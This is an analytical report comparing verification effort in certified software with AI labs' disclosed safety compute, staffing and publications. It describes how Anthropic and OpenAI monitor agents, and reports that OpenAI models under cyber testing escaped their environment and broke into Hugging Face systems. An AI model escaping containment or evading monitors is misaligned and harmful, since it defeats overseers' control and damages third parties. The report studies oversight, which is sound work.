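Proof took 6.5% of the effort on SHOLIS, a far smaller share than on seL4. The SHOLIS engineers wrote in SPARK, a restricted programming language designed to make proofs easier, and proved full correctness only for the most critical parts. The seL4 team verified C code that handles memory directly. Most of the effort in the first and larger stage of its proof went into facts that must stay true throughout the kernel's operation, such as that no reference in use points to the wrong kind of object. Software designed for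 verification from the start can evidently take much less effort to verify.

### What cheaper code would do to the share

AI coding tools could raise verification's share of project effort even if nobody did any more verification. On SHOLIS, detailed design and coding took 17.5% of the effort. If a tool had halved that work and changed nothing else, verification's share would have risen from 47.5% to 52%. If the tool had eliminated the work, the share would have reached 58%.

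Verification's share of effort could also fall, because the same tools can write tests. If they had halved the effort on both coding and unit testing, SHOLIS's verification share would have dropped to 44%. Unit testing took more effort than coding, so the same percentage saving has a greater effect there.

Earlier automation gives some idea of what to expect. Harpia generated code automatically with a qualified tool, and its verification team was still larger than its coding team. Airbus chose to automate both design and unit verification, with a target of cutting each by 75%. Suppose that verification takes 70 of 100 units of cost, including 30 for unit verification, and that design takes another 10. Meeting Airbus's target would reduce the total to 70 units, of which 47.5 would be verification. Verification spending would fall by almost a third, but its share of the total would only fall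 from 70% to 68%.

No certified project seems to have published its effort before and after adopting AI coding tools. Such a record would need to separate time spent writing code from time spent producing evidence that a certification authority accepts. If AI writes the code but engineers still have to review every line and test result by hand, verification's share of total effort will rise. If AI also produces proofs that a trusted program can check, the most expensive part of a project like seL4 could become cheap.

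### The range that the evidence supports

The public evidence on verification shares is small and varied:

| Source | Software | Basis | Verification share |
|---|---|---|---|
| European questionnaire | avionics, most commonly Level C | ten organisations' figures for the project budget, including certification | 40% |
| King | SHOLIS, SIL 4 under British defence standards | recorded effort by activity | 44–48%, or 60% without management and familiarisation |
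| COCOMO II | software with "very high" required reliability | cost model, if all the extra effort is verification | 45% |
| Harpia | Level A flight controls | recorded total and team sizes | unknown |
| Brahmi and colleagues | Airbus cockpit software | company staff's statement, without a breakdown | about 70% |
| Moy and Ledinot | avionics, extreme case | NASA call for research proposals | up to 88% |
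| seL4 team | research kernel, not certified | recorded effort, and a forecast for a similar kernel | 90% recorded, 75% forecast |

A defensible range for verification's share of software effort at the more demanding levels is 40 to 70%, with about half as the best single figure. The lower end comes from the questionnaire and SHOLIS, and the upper end from Airbus. The range excludes seL4 because it was not a certification project, and the 88% figure because it describes an extreme and no project record supports it. The share is probably lower for Level D software, which has far fewer verification objectives, but no public record confirms this.

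"Half or more" is therefore believable, but "about half" fits the evidence better. The range is a judgement rather than a statistical estimate, because only SHOLIS had both a demanding safety standard and a record of the effort spent on each activity. Certification accounts for only part of the share, since integration and testing already take almost a third of the effort in COCOMO II's standard breakdown.

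## What AI companies have disclosed about compute and money for safety

No frontier AI lab appears to have published a full account of what it spends on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have released three main percentages between them: a promise from 2023, a measurement from one week in July 2026, and an estimate from August 2026 of the compute used for monitoring. Each is a share of a different quantity of compute, so comparing OpenAI's 20% with Anthropic's 6% doesn't establish which company spends more on safety.

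### OpenAI's promise of 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to look for ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years, and hoped to solve the main technical problems in that time.

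OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute covered only research on future systems. The company treated safety work on current products such as ChatGPT as separate. The 20% was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so any it secured later did not count.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and had 400 units two years later. If the team kept 20 units throughout, its share would have fallen from 20% to 5%. On a less generous reading, the 20 units were a total to be spread over four years, so the team would have had an average of 5 units a year, or just over 1% of the larger capacity. OpenAI never said publicly which reading it meant.

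Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team, ten months after announcing it, and moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Later that month, Fortune reported that the team had never received close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Fortune relied on about six anonymous sources, but Leike's public complaint supports their account. OpenAI had published neither the amount it promised nor the amount it delivered, so outsiders couldn't check.

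### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic released a measured figure three years later, on 17 September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The report covers how much of Anthropic's AI R&D its own models perform, how it oversees their work, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic had a practical reason to include compute, which it called "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). Chips draw power and appear on invoices, but an outsider would struggle to check how researchers divide their time between safety and other work.

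From 13 to 20 July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI R&D compute for safety research. R&D compute excludes the compute used to serve customers. If R&D took half of the company's compute that week, safety research took about 3% of the total.

Anthropic considers the 6% figure conservative, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). The figure excludes work that improved both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute for safeguard classifiers (models that screen for misuse).

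The rule on mixed work could make a large difference to the reported safety share. Suppose 6% of R&D compute goes to research that helps only safety, and another 10% goes to work that helps both safety and capabilities. Under Anthropic's rule, the safety share is 6%. A company that counted all the mixed work as safety would report 16% for the same activities. The 6% is best read as a minimum for R&D compute that benefits safety, and nobody can tell how much higher the true figure is without knowing the size of the mixed category.

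A single week is also a small sample, because one large training run can occupy much of a lab's hardware for weeks. For example, a lab might use 6 units of compute for safety research and 94 for other R&D, including 40 for one such run. If the run ends and nothing replaces it, safety's share rises from 6% to 10% with no change in safety research. Anthropic hopes to continue publishing the data, and a year of weekly figures would show whether July was typical.

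Even a perfect count of compute would measure only one kind of spending. Safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, as Anthropic pointed out, so a 6% share of compute is compatible with a much larger share of staff. If 15 of a lab's 100 researchers work on safety and each uses a third as much compute as a capabilities researcher, safety accounts for 5.6% of the compute.

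However, low use of compute doesn't prove that safety researchers need little of it. Leike's team wanted more than it received. If a lab gives its safety researchers few chips, they will tend to choose projects that need few chips, and their measured use will then make their needs look modest. Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, but the company also has an interest in giving it because its published share is low.

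The 6% figure is Anthropic's own estimate until outside evaluators report on it. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a detailed summary on a Korean developers' forum, lists two requirements for verifying it: the company must publish its definitions along with the results, and someone must rerun the workload-sorting program on a random sample of workloads. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

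### The disputed 12%

Anthropic's disclosure also contains a figure of 12%, and press reports disagree about its meaning. PyTorchKR and IT之家 describe it as safety's share of the compute for AI-led R&D, which is research and development that AI models largely carry out themselves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-led R&D's share of all AI R&D compute, in which case it doesn't measure safety work.

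Anthropic's other measurements make both readings plausible. To measure how much R&D its Claude models do, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and models did the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of the work entirely on its own.

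The 26% is a share of work, not of compute. Claude could lead a quarter of the work and use only 12% of the compute if people still directed the largest training runs, which would fit EconoTimes' reading. Two of the policies Anthropic discussed, reserving compute for safety and limiting how much compute AI research agents can use, would also fit that reading, because a company interested in both might well publish one number for each.

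The other reading is also arithmetically possible. If safety takes 12% of the compute for AI-led R&D and 6% of the compute for all AI R&D, then AI-led work can use at most half of the total. If it used 26%, the same as its share of the work, safety would take 3.9% of the compute for the remaining R&D, about a third of its share in AI-led R&D. That is possible if safety researchers delegate many experiments to Claude while people run the big training jobs.

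The disputed figure is more likely to mean safety's share of AI-led R&D, because two detailed reports independently describe it that way, while EconoTimes' article is short and appeared five weeks later. This evidence is too weak to rely on. All three reports agree on the 6%, which is better for comparison with certified software because it covers all of Anthropic's AI R&D.

### The oversight of Anthropic's agents

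The disclosure also shows how little human time some safety work takes. Around 30,000 agents were running at once on Anthropic's most heavily used internal platform alone. A monitor checks the agents' actions before they take effect. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total.

A second system reads the record afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. The most serious, about 50 a week, go to a human reviewer. If each takes an hour to read, reviewing them takes little more than one full-time job. Engineers must also build and maintain the monitors, but models do nearly all of the checking. An outside count of safety staff would therefore miss most of this activity. The compute figure may also miss much of it, because safeguard classifiers don't count towards the 6%.

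### OpenAI's monitoring overhead

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) puts the compute used by the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model to produce output, rather than training it.

Two events led to the new monitoring. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped the test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety policy.

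OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. During the pause, staff strengthened the research systems, tested them for weaknesses and extended the monitoring. When OpenAI published its account, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold.

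The monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the short piece of text a model produces at each step. If they find something suspicious, more powerful and more expensive models examine the agent's actions and available reasoning for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat the safeguards. The most serious alerts go to staff, who must pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

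OpenAI requires this for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools. For Astra, the rule covers all inference with tools. It doesn't cover ordinary chatbot conversations with less capable models or many other uses of compute.

The 20% is therefore much less than 20% of OpenAI's compute. Suppose OpenAI uses 100 units of compute for everything except the new monitoring, and 30 of them are inference that the rule covers. Monitoring adds 20% of 30, or 6 units, which is 5.7% of the new total of 106. If the rule covered 10 units, the share would be 2%. Even if OpenAI monitored all 100 units, monitoring would be 16.7% of the total. OpenAI has not published how much of its compute the rule covers, so outsiders can't tell which case is closest.

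The 20% figure also overstates how much compute monitoring adds to a training run. A reinforcement-learning run uses compute both to generate attempts and to update the model. If generating attempts takes 60% of the compute, a 20% overhead on that part adds 12% to the total. Constantin (2026) did not make this distinction in The Next Web article *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, writing that the system adds about 20% to the compute cost of whatever it covers. Constantin also reported that OpenAI will not bill customers for the overhead, so the company has to pay for it itself.

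Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 20% may cover almost entirely different work. Anthropic counted research but not safeguard classifiers, while OpenAI counted only monitoring, not alignment research. If each company used the other's definition, either could turn out to spend more.

The pause had costs that a percentage of compute would not measure. OpenAI wrote that the stronger security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount. The only public number is an estimate by experts, reported in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), that the investigation of the Hugging Face incident used between $4 million and $15 million of compute. That estimate excludes the delay, which could be far more expensive for a company racing its competitors. If OpenAI used the chips for other useful work during the two weeks, the delay cost less.

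Safety's share of R&D compute also rises when a lab pauses its largest training runs but continues safety research, even if that research uses no more compute than before. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first, so a measurement in August might have shown an unusually high share even without a lasting change in the company's priorities.

### Money in Anthropic's share filing

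Companies that want to sell shares to the public must disclose much more about their finances than private companies do. Anthropic took this step on 26 October, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator. The filing describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The duty to balance these interests legally allows the board to spend on safety at the expense of profit, but it doesn't set a minimum.

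Anthropic could afford to spend more on safety. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. In the first half of 2026 it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. However, Anthropic had also committed to roughly $800 billion of future spending on compute, so it has less money to spare than these figures suggest.

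Knowing Anthropic's total research spending and staff numbers would not be enough to work out what it spends on safety. US accounting rules require a company to report its research and development expense, but not to separate safety research from the rest. Applying the 6% to that expense would not work either, because the expense includes salaries as well as chips, and the 6% covers one week of compute.

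Mowshowitz read the filing closely and did not include a safety budget among his ten main findings. He criticised Anthropic for playing down the dangers of AI and its willingness to pay real costs for safety. A company has reason to do this in a share prospectus, since investors may see expensive safety work as a threat to profits. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) addresses a different audience and begins its assessment with the technical problems of AI safety, but the company organised it around five desired outcomes rather than spending.

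A small percentage can still be a large sum. If a lab spent $10 billion a year on R&D compute and devoted 6% of it to safety, its safety compute would cost $600 million a year. Harpia's entire Level A flight-control project took about 34,000 working days over four and a half years, which would have cost about $41 million at $1,200 a day. The lab's safety compute for one year would cost nearly 15 times as much.

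### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the three other large Western developers, do not appear to have published what share of their compute or spending goes to safety. All three belong to larger companies whose accounts combine AI with other businesses, such as advertising and rockets, so even a detailed financial statement might not separate out AI research.

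Outside estimates can't show what share of compute goes to safety. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* presents estimates of how much computing capacity OpenAI, Anthropic and these three developers use for research, training and inference. The estimates cover the chips each developer uses instead of those it owns because some developers rent most of their chips, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains. They give a rough total for each developer, but not the amount used for safety, because outsiders can't tell whether a chip is running a safety experiment or a capabilities experiment.

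Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that labs already know how much compute they used to train each model and could publish it immediately. These figures would be easier to compare than figures on safety, because nobody would need to decide which work counts as safety. They would show the size of the training runs that compete with safety research for chips, but not how much safety research a lab does.

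### Proposed rules for classifying compute

Several researchers want labs to publish how they use all their compute, mainly so that governments or the labs themselves can slow AI development by limiting the compute used to make models more capable. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that some proposals would also reserve a minimum share for safety research. Both measures require an agreed way to classify compute, which would also make safety spending easier to compare.

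The most detailed scheme comes from Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. A company would record every job that runs on its chips, including who ran it, on which type of chip and for how long. It would convert the hours into a common unit, since an hour on a new chip does more work than an hour on an old one. Staff and AI models would then sort the jobs into categories. Larsen and Dean's blog version shows two invented disclosures, one for a lab without limits and one for a lab that has shifted compute away from capabilities:

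| Category | What it covers | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | running models for customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, "trained on" | customer use that feeds back into capabilities | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers | monitors that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | all R&D outside the next category | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | R&D with minimal benefit to capabilities | 4% | 11% |
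| Idle | spare chips, downtime and chips not yet in use | 7% | 7% |

The scheme also covers internal inference, such as evaluations and coding agents, and divides it according to whether it significantly helps capabilities.

The first invented lab happens to resemble Anthropic. It uses 4 of its 68 units of R&D compute, or 5.9%, for non-capabilities R&D. It could also report that this research takes 4% of all its compute, or 8% if safeguard classifiers are included. If it added the classifiers to both the safety work and the R&D total, it could report 11%. All four numbers would be accurate, so a company free to choose its own definition could publish whichever looked best.

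In the scheme, work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities, as it did in Anthropic's disclosure. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, explain such a rule by pointing out that a company under a limit on capabilities work would have a strong incentive to describe that work as something else. They would therefore rather count harmless work as capabilities than let useful capabilities work escape the limit. They pay little attention to activities that use hardly any compute, because misclassifying those would barely affect the total.

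These choices make sense for slowing AI development but less sense for measuring safety effort. A researcher who spends a year on theory using almost no compute would hardly appear in the figures. Alignment methods that also make a model more useful would count against the company's limit, even though they might do more for safety than many projects in the non-capabilities category.

The opposite error is also possible, because non-capabilities work is not necessarily safety work. Westover and Sheffield exclude both "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development" from capabilities. A lab could therefore increase its non-capabilities share by moving compute from training new models to improving its phone app, without doing more safety research. Disclosures would have to list safety separately for readers to compare safety spending between labs. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures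 as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) does this in a simpler example, which splits compute into AI R&D, safety R&D and external inference.

According to Lifland, auditors would have to check that the company uses the compute they can see as it claims, and that it has no other compute hidden. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish their figures every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects. The projects would be chosen at random, weighted by compute, so a large misclassified project would be more likely to come up than a small one. Auditors or the public could then judge whether the projects belonged in that category.

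Dean and Larsen think a company determined to cheat could cause an error of about 6%, even with strong auditing measures. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could exceed the 4% that their first hypothetical lab uses for non-capabilities R&D. Such an audit could reliably detect that a lab had moved a third of its compute away from capabilities, but it might not detect a doubling of the lab's safety share from 4% to 8%.

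## Outside counts of safety staff and safety publications

The compute figures come from the labs, which choose what to measure and when. Outsiders can count only what they can see, mainly staff, job advertisements and publications. No frontier lab appears to publish how many safety staff it has, so nobody can check the outside counts against an official figure.

### Olson's 3.4%

The most quoted staff figure comes from Bloomberg technology columnist Parmy Olson. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (18 March 2026), she wrote that the people working to make AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". She called her staffing numbers a rough estimate.

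Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of Olson's column, reports that she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety, or 3.4% of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI). Mentat adds that Olson did not disclose her counting method or define "safety role". The summary is a weak source, but its arithmetic is consistent and it matches the tone of the column.

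Mentat gives safety staff numbers for only two of the four companies, roughly 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. These numbers may come from other reports rather than Olson's own count. If they are part of her total of 373, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 safety staff between them.

That is enough to roughly estimate the share of safety staff at individual companies. Olson's *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026) had given that company's size six weeks earlier. Even if all 170 people worked at Anthropic and none at DeepMind, they would have made up 8.5% of Anthropic's staff. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a blog post about the column, so 200 safety staff would have been 4.4% of its workforce.

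The staff totals are uncertain too. Intelligibberish put Anthropic at about 1,500 employees, while Olson put it at about 2,000. If Anthropic had 100 safety staff, they would be 6.7% of employees by Intelligibberish's count and 5% by Olson's.

The totals also went out of date quickly. The Information put Anthropic at around 3,000 employees in May. By 30 September it had about 5,300, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the number from the company's registration filing. Anthropic's safety staff would have had to grow by a factor of more than two and a half since February to keep their share constant. OpenAI was planning to reach 8,000 employees by the end of the year. The 3.4% therefore describes March 2026, and the share could have risen or fallen a lot since then.

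Safety staff's share of headcount can also differ from their share of spending. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's personnel expenses were $3.152 billion for the first half of 2026. If 3.4% of that had gone to safety staff, the company would have spent about $107 million on them. If each had cost twice the company average, the same number of people would have cost about $214 million, or 6.8% of personnel expenses. Safety researchers are well paid. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks.

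### The field count of 2025

A September 2025 spreadsheet covering the whole field of AI safety has far smaller numbers for the same companies. It lists 70 organisations that do technical research, with 645 full-time equivalents (FTEs), or 620 without the three organisations that had closed. A second list covers policy, governance and advocacy, with 489 FTEs at 45 organisations.

| Company | Technical safety research | Governance |
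|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | not listed |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 |
| Meta | 5 | not listed |
| xAI | not listed | not listed |

The researcher who compiled the lists used an AI search tool to find organisations, then estimated each one's staff numbers from its website. For the large labs, the researcher estimated how many people had produced their research agendas and published work. The counts include only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability.

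One reader was surprised that the numbers for Anthropic and DeepMind were so small. The compiler conceded that they might be too low because both companies were growing fast, and that many other employees might work on safety some of the time. For example, a lab with 15 full-time safety researchers and another 100 employees who each spend a fifth of their time on safety would have 35 FTEs of safety work, more than twice what the spreadsheet would show.

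Another reader objected that the spreadsheet counts only people at organisations known for AI safety. It misses, for example, university researchers who do similar work under another name. It also overcounts, because it lists one organisation twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another.

The spreadsheet lists 85 technical researchers at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Olson's total for the same three companies and xAI is more than four times as high. Growth over the six months between the two counts can explain only a little of this difference. The spreadsheet's compiler estimated that the field's technical staff had been growing by 21% a year, which would have raised the 85 to about 94 by March. Most of the difference must come from whom each count included.

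### How OpenAI can have 15 or 200 safety staff

Many kinds of lab employees could be called safety staff. The strictest count includes only full-time alignment or interpretability researchers. A broader one adds the people who test models for dangerous capabilities and the engineers who build misuse filters. A count could also include the trust-and-safety staff who investigate fraud and abuse and close the accounts responsible, the security engineers who protect models from theft, and the policy staff who write the rules for when the company may release a model.

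All of these staff may prevent serious harm, but much of their work would exist at any large internet company. Banks also employ fraud investigators, who aren't counted as AI safety researchers. But a lab could lose control of a dangerous model if its security fails, no matter how good its alignment research is.

Job advertisements give some idea of how varied the field is. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* used the skill labels on a job board run by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity concerned with AI risk. It found that 43% of the postings were labelled "research", 24.4% "policy" and 18.7% "information security", and some had several labels. If OpenAI's 200 safety staff had the same mix, about 86 of them would do research, and some of those would study policy.

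Reorganisations can also change a count. According to Intelligibberish, OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months, and moved its seven members to other parts of the company. The team was supposed to ensure that OpenAI's work benefits humanity. A count of people on teams with "alignment" in their names would fall by seven, even if some of those people continued the same work elsewhere.

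The choice of denominator widens the range further. OpenAI doesn't appear to publish how many researchers it employs, so the last column below assumes that they make up a quarter of its 4,500 employees, or 1,125 people:

| Who counts as safety staff | Number | Share of all employees | Share of research staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| full-time technical safety researchers, from the 2025 field count | 15 | 0.3% | 1.3% |
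| researchers among the 200, if they are 43% | 86 | 1.9% | 7.6% |
| everyone in the broad count that Mentat reports | 200 | 4.4% | 17.8% |

Estimates of OpenAI's safety share range from 0.3% to almost 18%, and both extremes are poor estimates. The 0.3% relies on a count of 15 people that is six months older than the staff total, made by someone who thought such numbers might be too low. The 17.8% comes from dividing a group that probably includes policy and trust-and-safety staff by a total that excludes them. The middle row compares researchers with researchers, so its 7.6% is the most sensible of the three shares of research staff, but it depends on two assumptions that nobody outside OpenAI can check.

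### What job advertisements add

Labs advertise many of their vacancies publicly, and outsiders can sort them by function. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, did this for Epoch AI in early March 2026. Sales and related jobs made up 31% of vacancies at Anthropic, up from 17% a year earlier, and 28% at OpenAI, up from 18%. Research made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

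Denain and Hutcheson did not give safety its own category. Research vacancies include both safety and capabilities work, and some safety jobs would fall under engineering, security or policy. They did find that both companies were hiring far more people to sell AI than to research it. Each new salesperson lowers safety's share of total staff, even if the company cuts no safety jobs.

*What frontier AI labs are actually building* covers 3,156 job advertisements collected from 25 labs in May 2026 and has a category for trust and safety. It counts 58 trust-and-safety vacancies at OpenAI and 195 in sales and related work (29% of the company's total). OpenAI therefore had about 670 vacancies, nearly 9% of them in trust and safety.

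That is more than the 7% that Denain and Hutcheson found for all research at OpenAI two months earlier. The comparison is loose because the two projects used different categories, but it suggests that including trust and safety could easily double a count of OpenAI's safety vacancies, since safety research is only part of the 7%. The May collection dismisses the 58 jobs as something government contracts require. Even if that is why the jobs exist, the people hired could prevent harm.

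Vacancies are a poor guide to how many people already work in each area. Suppose a lab with 200 safety staff and 200 salespeople advertises 20 new safety jobs and 200 new sales jobs. Safety makes up 9% of these vacancies but half of the existing staff. Denain and Hutcheson also warn that a single advertisement might lead to one hire, ten or none.

OpenAI's existing staff almost certainly include a higher proportion of researchers than its vacancies do. If research made up 7% of its staff, as it does of its vacancies, OpenAI would have had only 315 researchers in March, and the 200 safety staff would equal 63% of that number. A company competing to build the most capable models is unlikely to divide its staff that way.

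Using total staff as the denominator can also skew comparisons between labs. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 advertised vacancies at xAI for work on human data, such as labelling examples for training. Other labs tend to outsource this work or hire for it less visibly. A lab that employs its own labellers has a larger staff, and so a lower safety share, than an otherwise identical lab that pays a contractor.

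Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes an archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job advertisements, which Epoch updates daily. Applying one definition of safety to the whole archive may produce a better series on how safety hiring has changed. The series would still provide little information about Google DeepMind, and it would miss people who move into safety from other jobs in the same company.

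### What three labs publish

Outsiders can count safety publications more easily than safety staff. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Its author used one of Google's Gemini models to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the share of safety work changed over time.

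Safety's share of publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind, and clearly fell at Anthropic. The fall at Anthropic surprised the author because people in AI safety generally regard it as the lab that gives safety the most resources. The author concluded that someone judging only by recent publications might rank OpenAI and Anthropic equally.

A simpler explanation for at least part of Anthropic's fall is where the company publishes. A reader pointed out that many of its safety posts appear only on a separate alignment website, which the study did not cover. These include work on lie detection, auditing models for hidden goals, and how one model can pass traits to another through seemingly unrelated data. If Anthropic moved more of its safety work to that website over the years, the safety share on its main blog would fall even if it were doing more safety research than ever. The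 author agreed that a second version of the study should include the missing posts.

The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so reclassifying one post could change a typical year's share by 17 percentage points. The uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlap or nearly do. Rounding adds another error. If ten titles each have a 40% chance of being about safety, rounding counts none of them as safety work, although about four probably are.

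A more basic problem is that labs choose what to publish. They withhold most research that would help competitors build better models, but have less reason to withhold safety research. If a lab publishes 8 of its 10 safety projects and 12 of its 90 capabilities projects, safety makes up 40% of its publications but only 10% of its projects.

Another effect works in the opposite direction at DeepMind, lowering safety's share of its papers compared with the other two labs. DeepMind does a lot of scientific research outside its main Gemini models, and it can publish that work without helping its rivals. Its figures also come from an index of papers, while the other two labs' figures come from public blogs for which the companies choose each item, so differences between DeepMind and the others are especially hard to interpret.

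In a publication count, a paper that took two people a month has the same weight as one that took 20 people a year. To address this, the study's author suggested weighting papers by their number of authors. That would help account for effort, but it would still miss unpublished work. Anthropic's measurement that safety research used 6% of its R&D compute is better evidence for comparing spending, because it includes unpublished projects.

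### Safety papers at the main conferences

A much larger study used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted from 2019 to 2026. Based on its title and abstract, each paper was put into one of four groups: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety group contained 2,328 papers, or 4.2%.

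| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. The three conferences had similar safety shares in earlier years, so its absence probably makes little difference.

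Safety's share grew about 25-fold, and the number of safety papers grew more than 100-fold. Changes in wording may explain some of this growth, but they are unlikely to explain most of a 25-fold increase. A 2019 paper on inputs that fool an image classifier might have presented the problem as one of accuracy, while a similar 2026 paper on chatbots would probably mention safety in its abstract. A model that reads only abstracts would then classify the two papers differently.

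The comparison with certified software also depends on which papers count as safety. A paper on making a model's answers more reliable falls in the second group, not in safety, but in avionics, checking that software gives correct answers would count as verification. Adding the second group would raise the share, though some of its papers have little to do with preventing serious harm.

Most of the safety papers came from outside the frontier labs. The researchers searched the full texts they could obtain, about 2,300, for authors' employers and funding acknowledgements. Google DeepMind was listed as an employer on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together the three companies contributed to at most about 10% of the papers searched, and less if some papers had authors from more than one of them. DeepMind staff led 42 of their 107 papers, and people elsewhere led the rest.

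The share of safety papers involving organisations and funders that specialise in AI safety has also shrunk, from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of the 954 that the researchers could check in 2026. The search covered a fixed list of organisations and only part of each paper, so the true numbers are probably higher. Still, most of the growth seems to come from university researchers and others with no visible connection to that list. The rise from 0.3% to 8.3% is therefore good evidence that academic interest has grown, but only weak evidence that the labs have raised their safety spending.

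The papers' topics also differ from the labs' daily safety work. Interpretability accounts for 28% of the safety papers and alignment training for 20%. Tests for dangerous capabilities and monitoring methods together account for less than 5%, although labs use both routinely. Conferences reward new methods, and a lab that runs an established test on another model has no new method to submit.

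## How much of the gap comes from what is counted and what can be tested

The 40 to 70% for certified software is a share of the labour on one product, while Anthropic's 6% is a share of the compute for all its research and development. The work differs too, because many AI safety researchers are still trying to find out how to check a large model. Comparing similar kinds of work shrinks the gap, but how much depends on numbers the labs have not published.

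### Matching each kind of work

At an AI lab, the closest match for verification is evaluation, red-teaming and quality testing. Quality testing counts because avionics verification covers every requirement, including those with little to do with safety. The hours a tester spends checking the spelling of a cockpit display menu count as verification. A lab that tests whether its new model writes working code is doing similar work, but would probably not call it safety work.

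Monitoring matches verification less closely, because a monitor is part of the running product. But the lab can also use the monitor's records to see how the model behaves outside the test environment. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists performance monitoring as part of assurance for machine learning, alongside verification and robustness testing. It is therefore reasonable to count at least some monitoring.

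Another question is whether grading during reinforcement learning counts as testing. Automatic graders check a huge number of the model's answers during training, and the grades look like test results, but their purpose is to change the model. In the records of SHOLIS, the naval helicopter system, programmers' informal tests are listed in the same row as coding. By that rule, grading during training counts as development.

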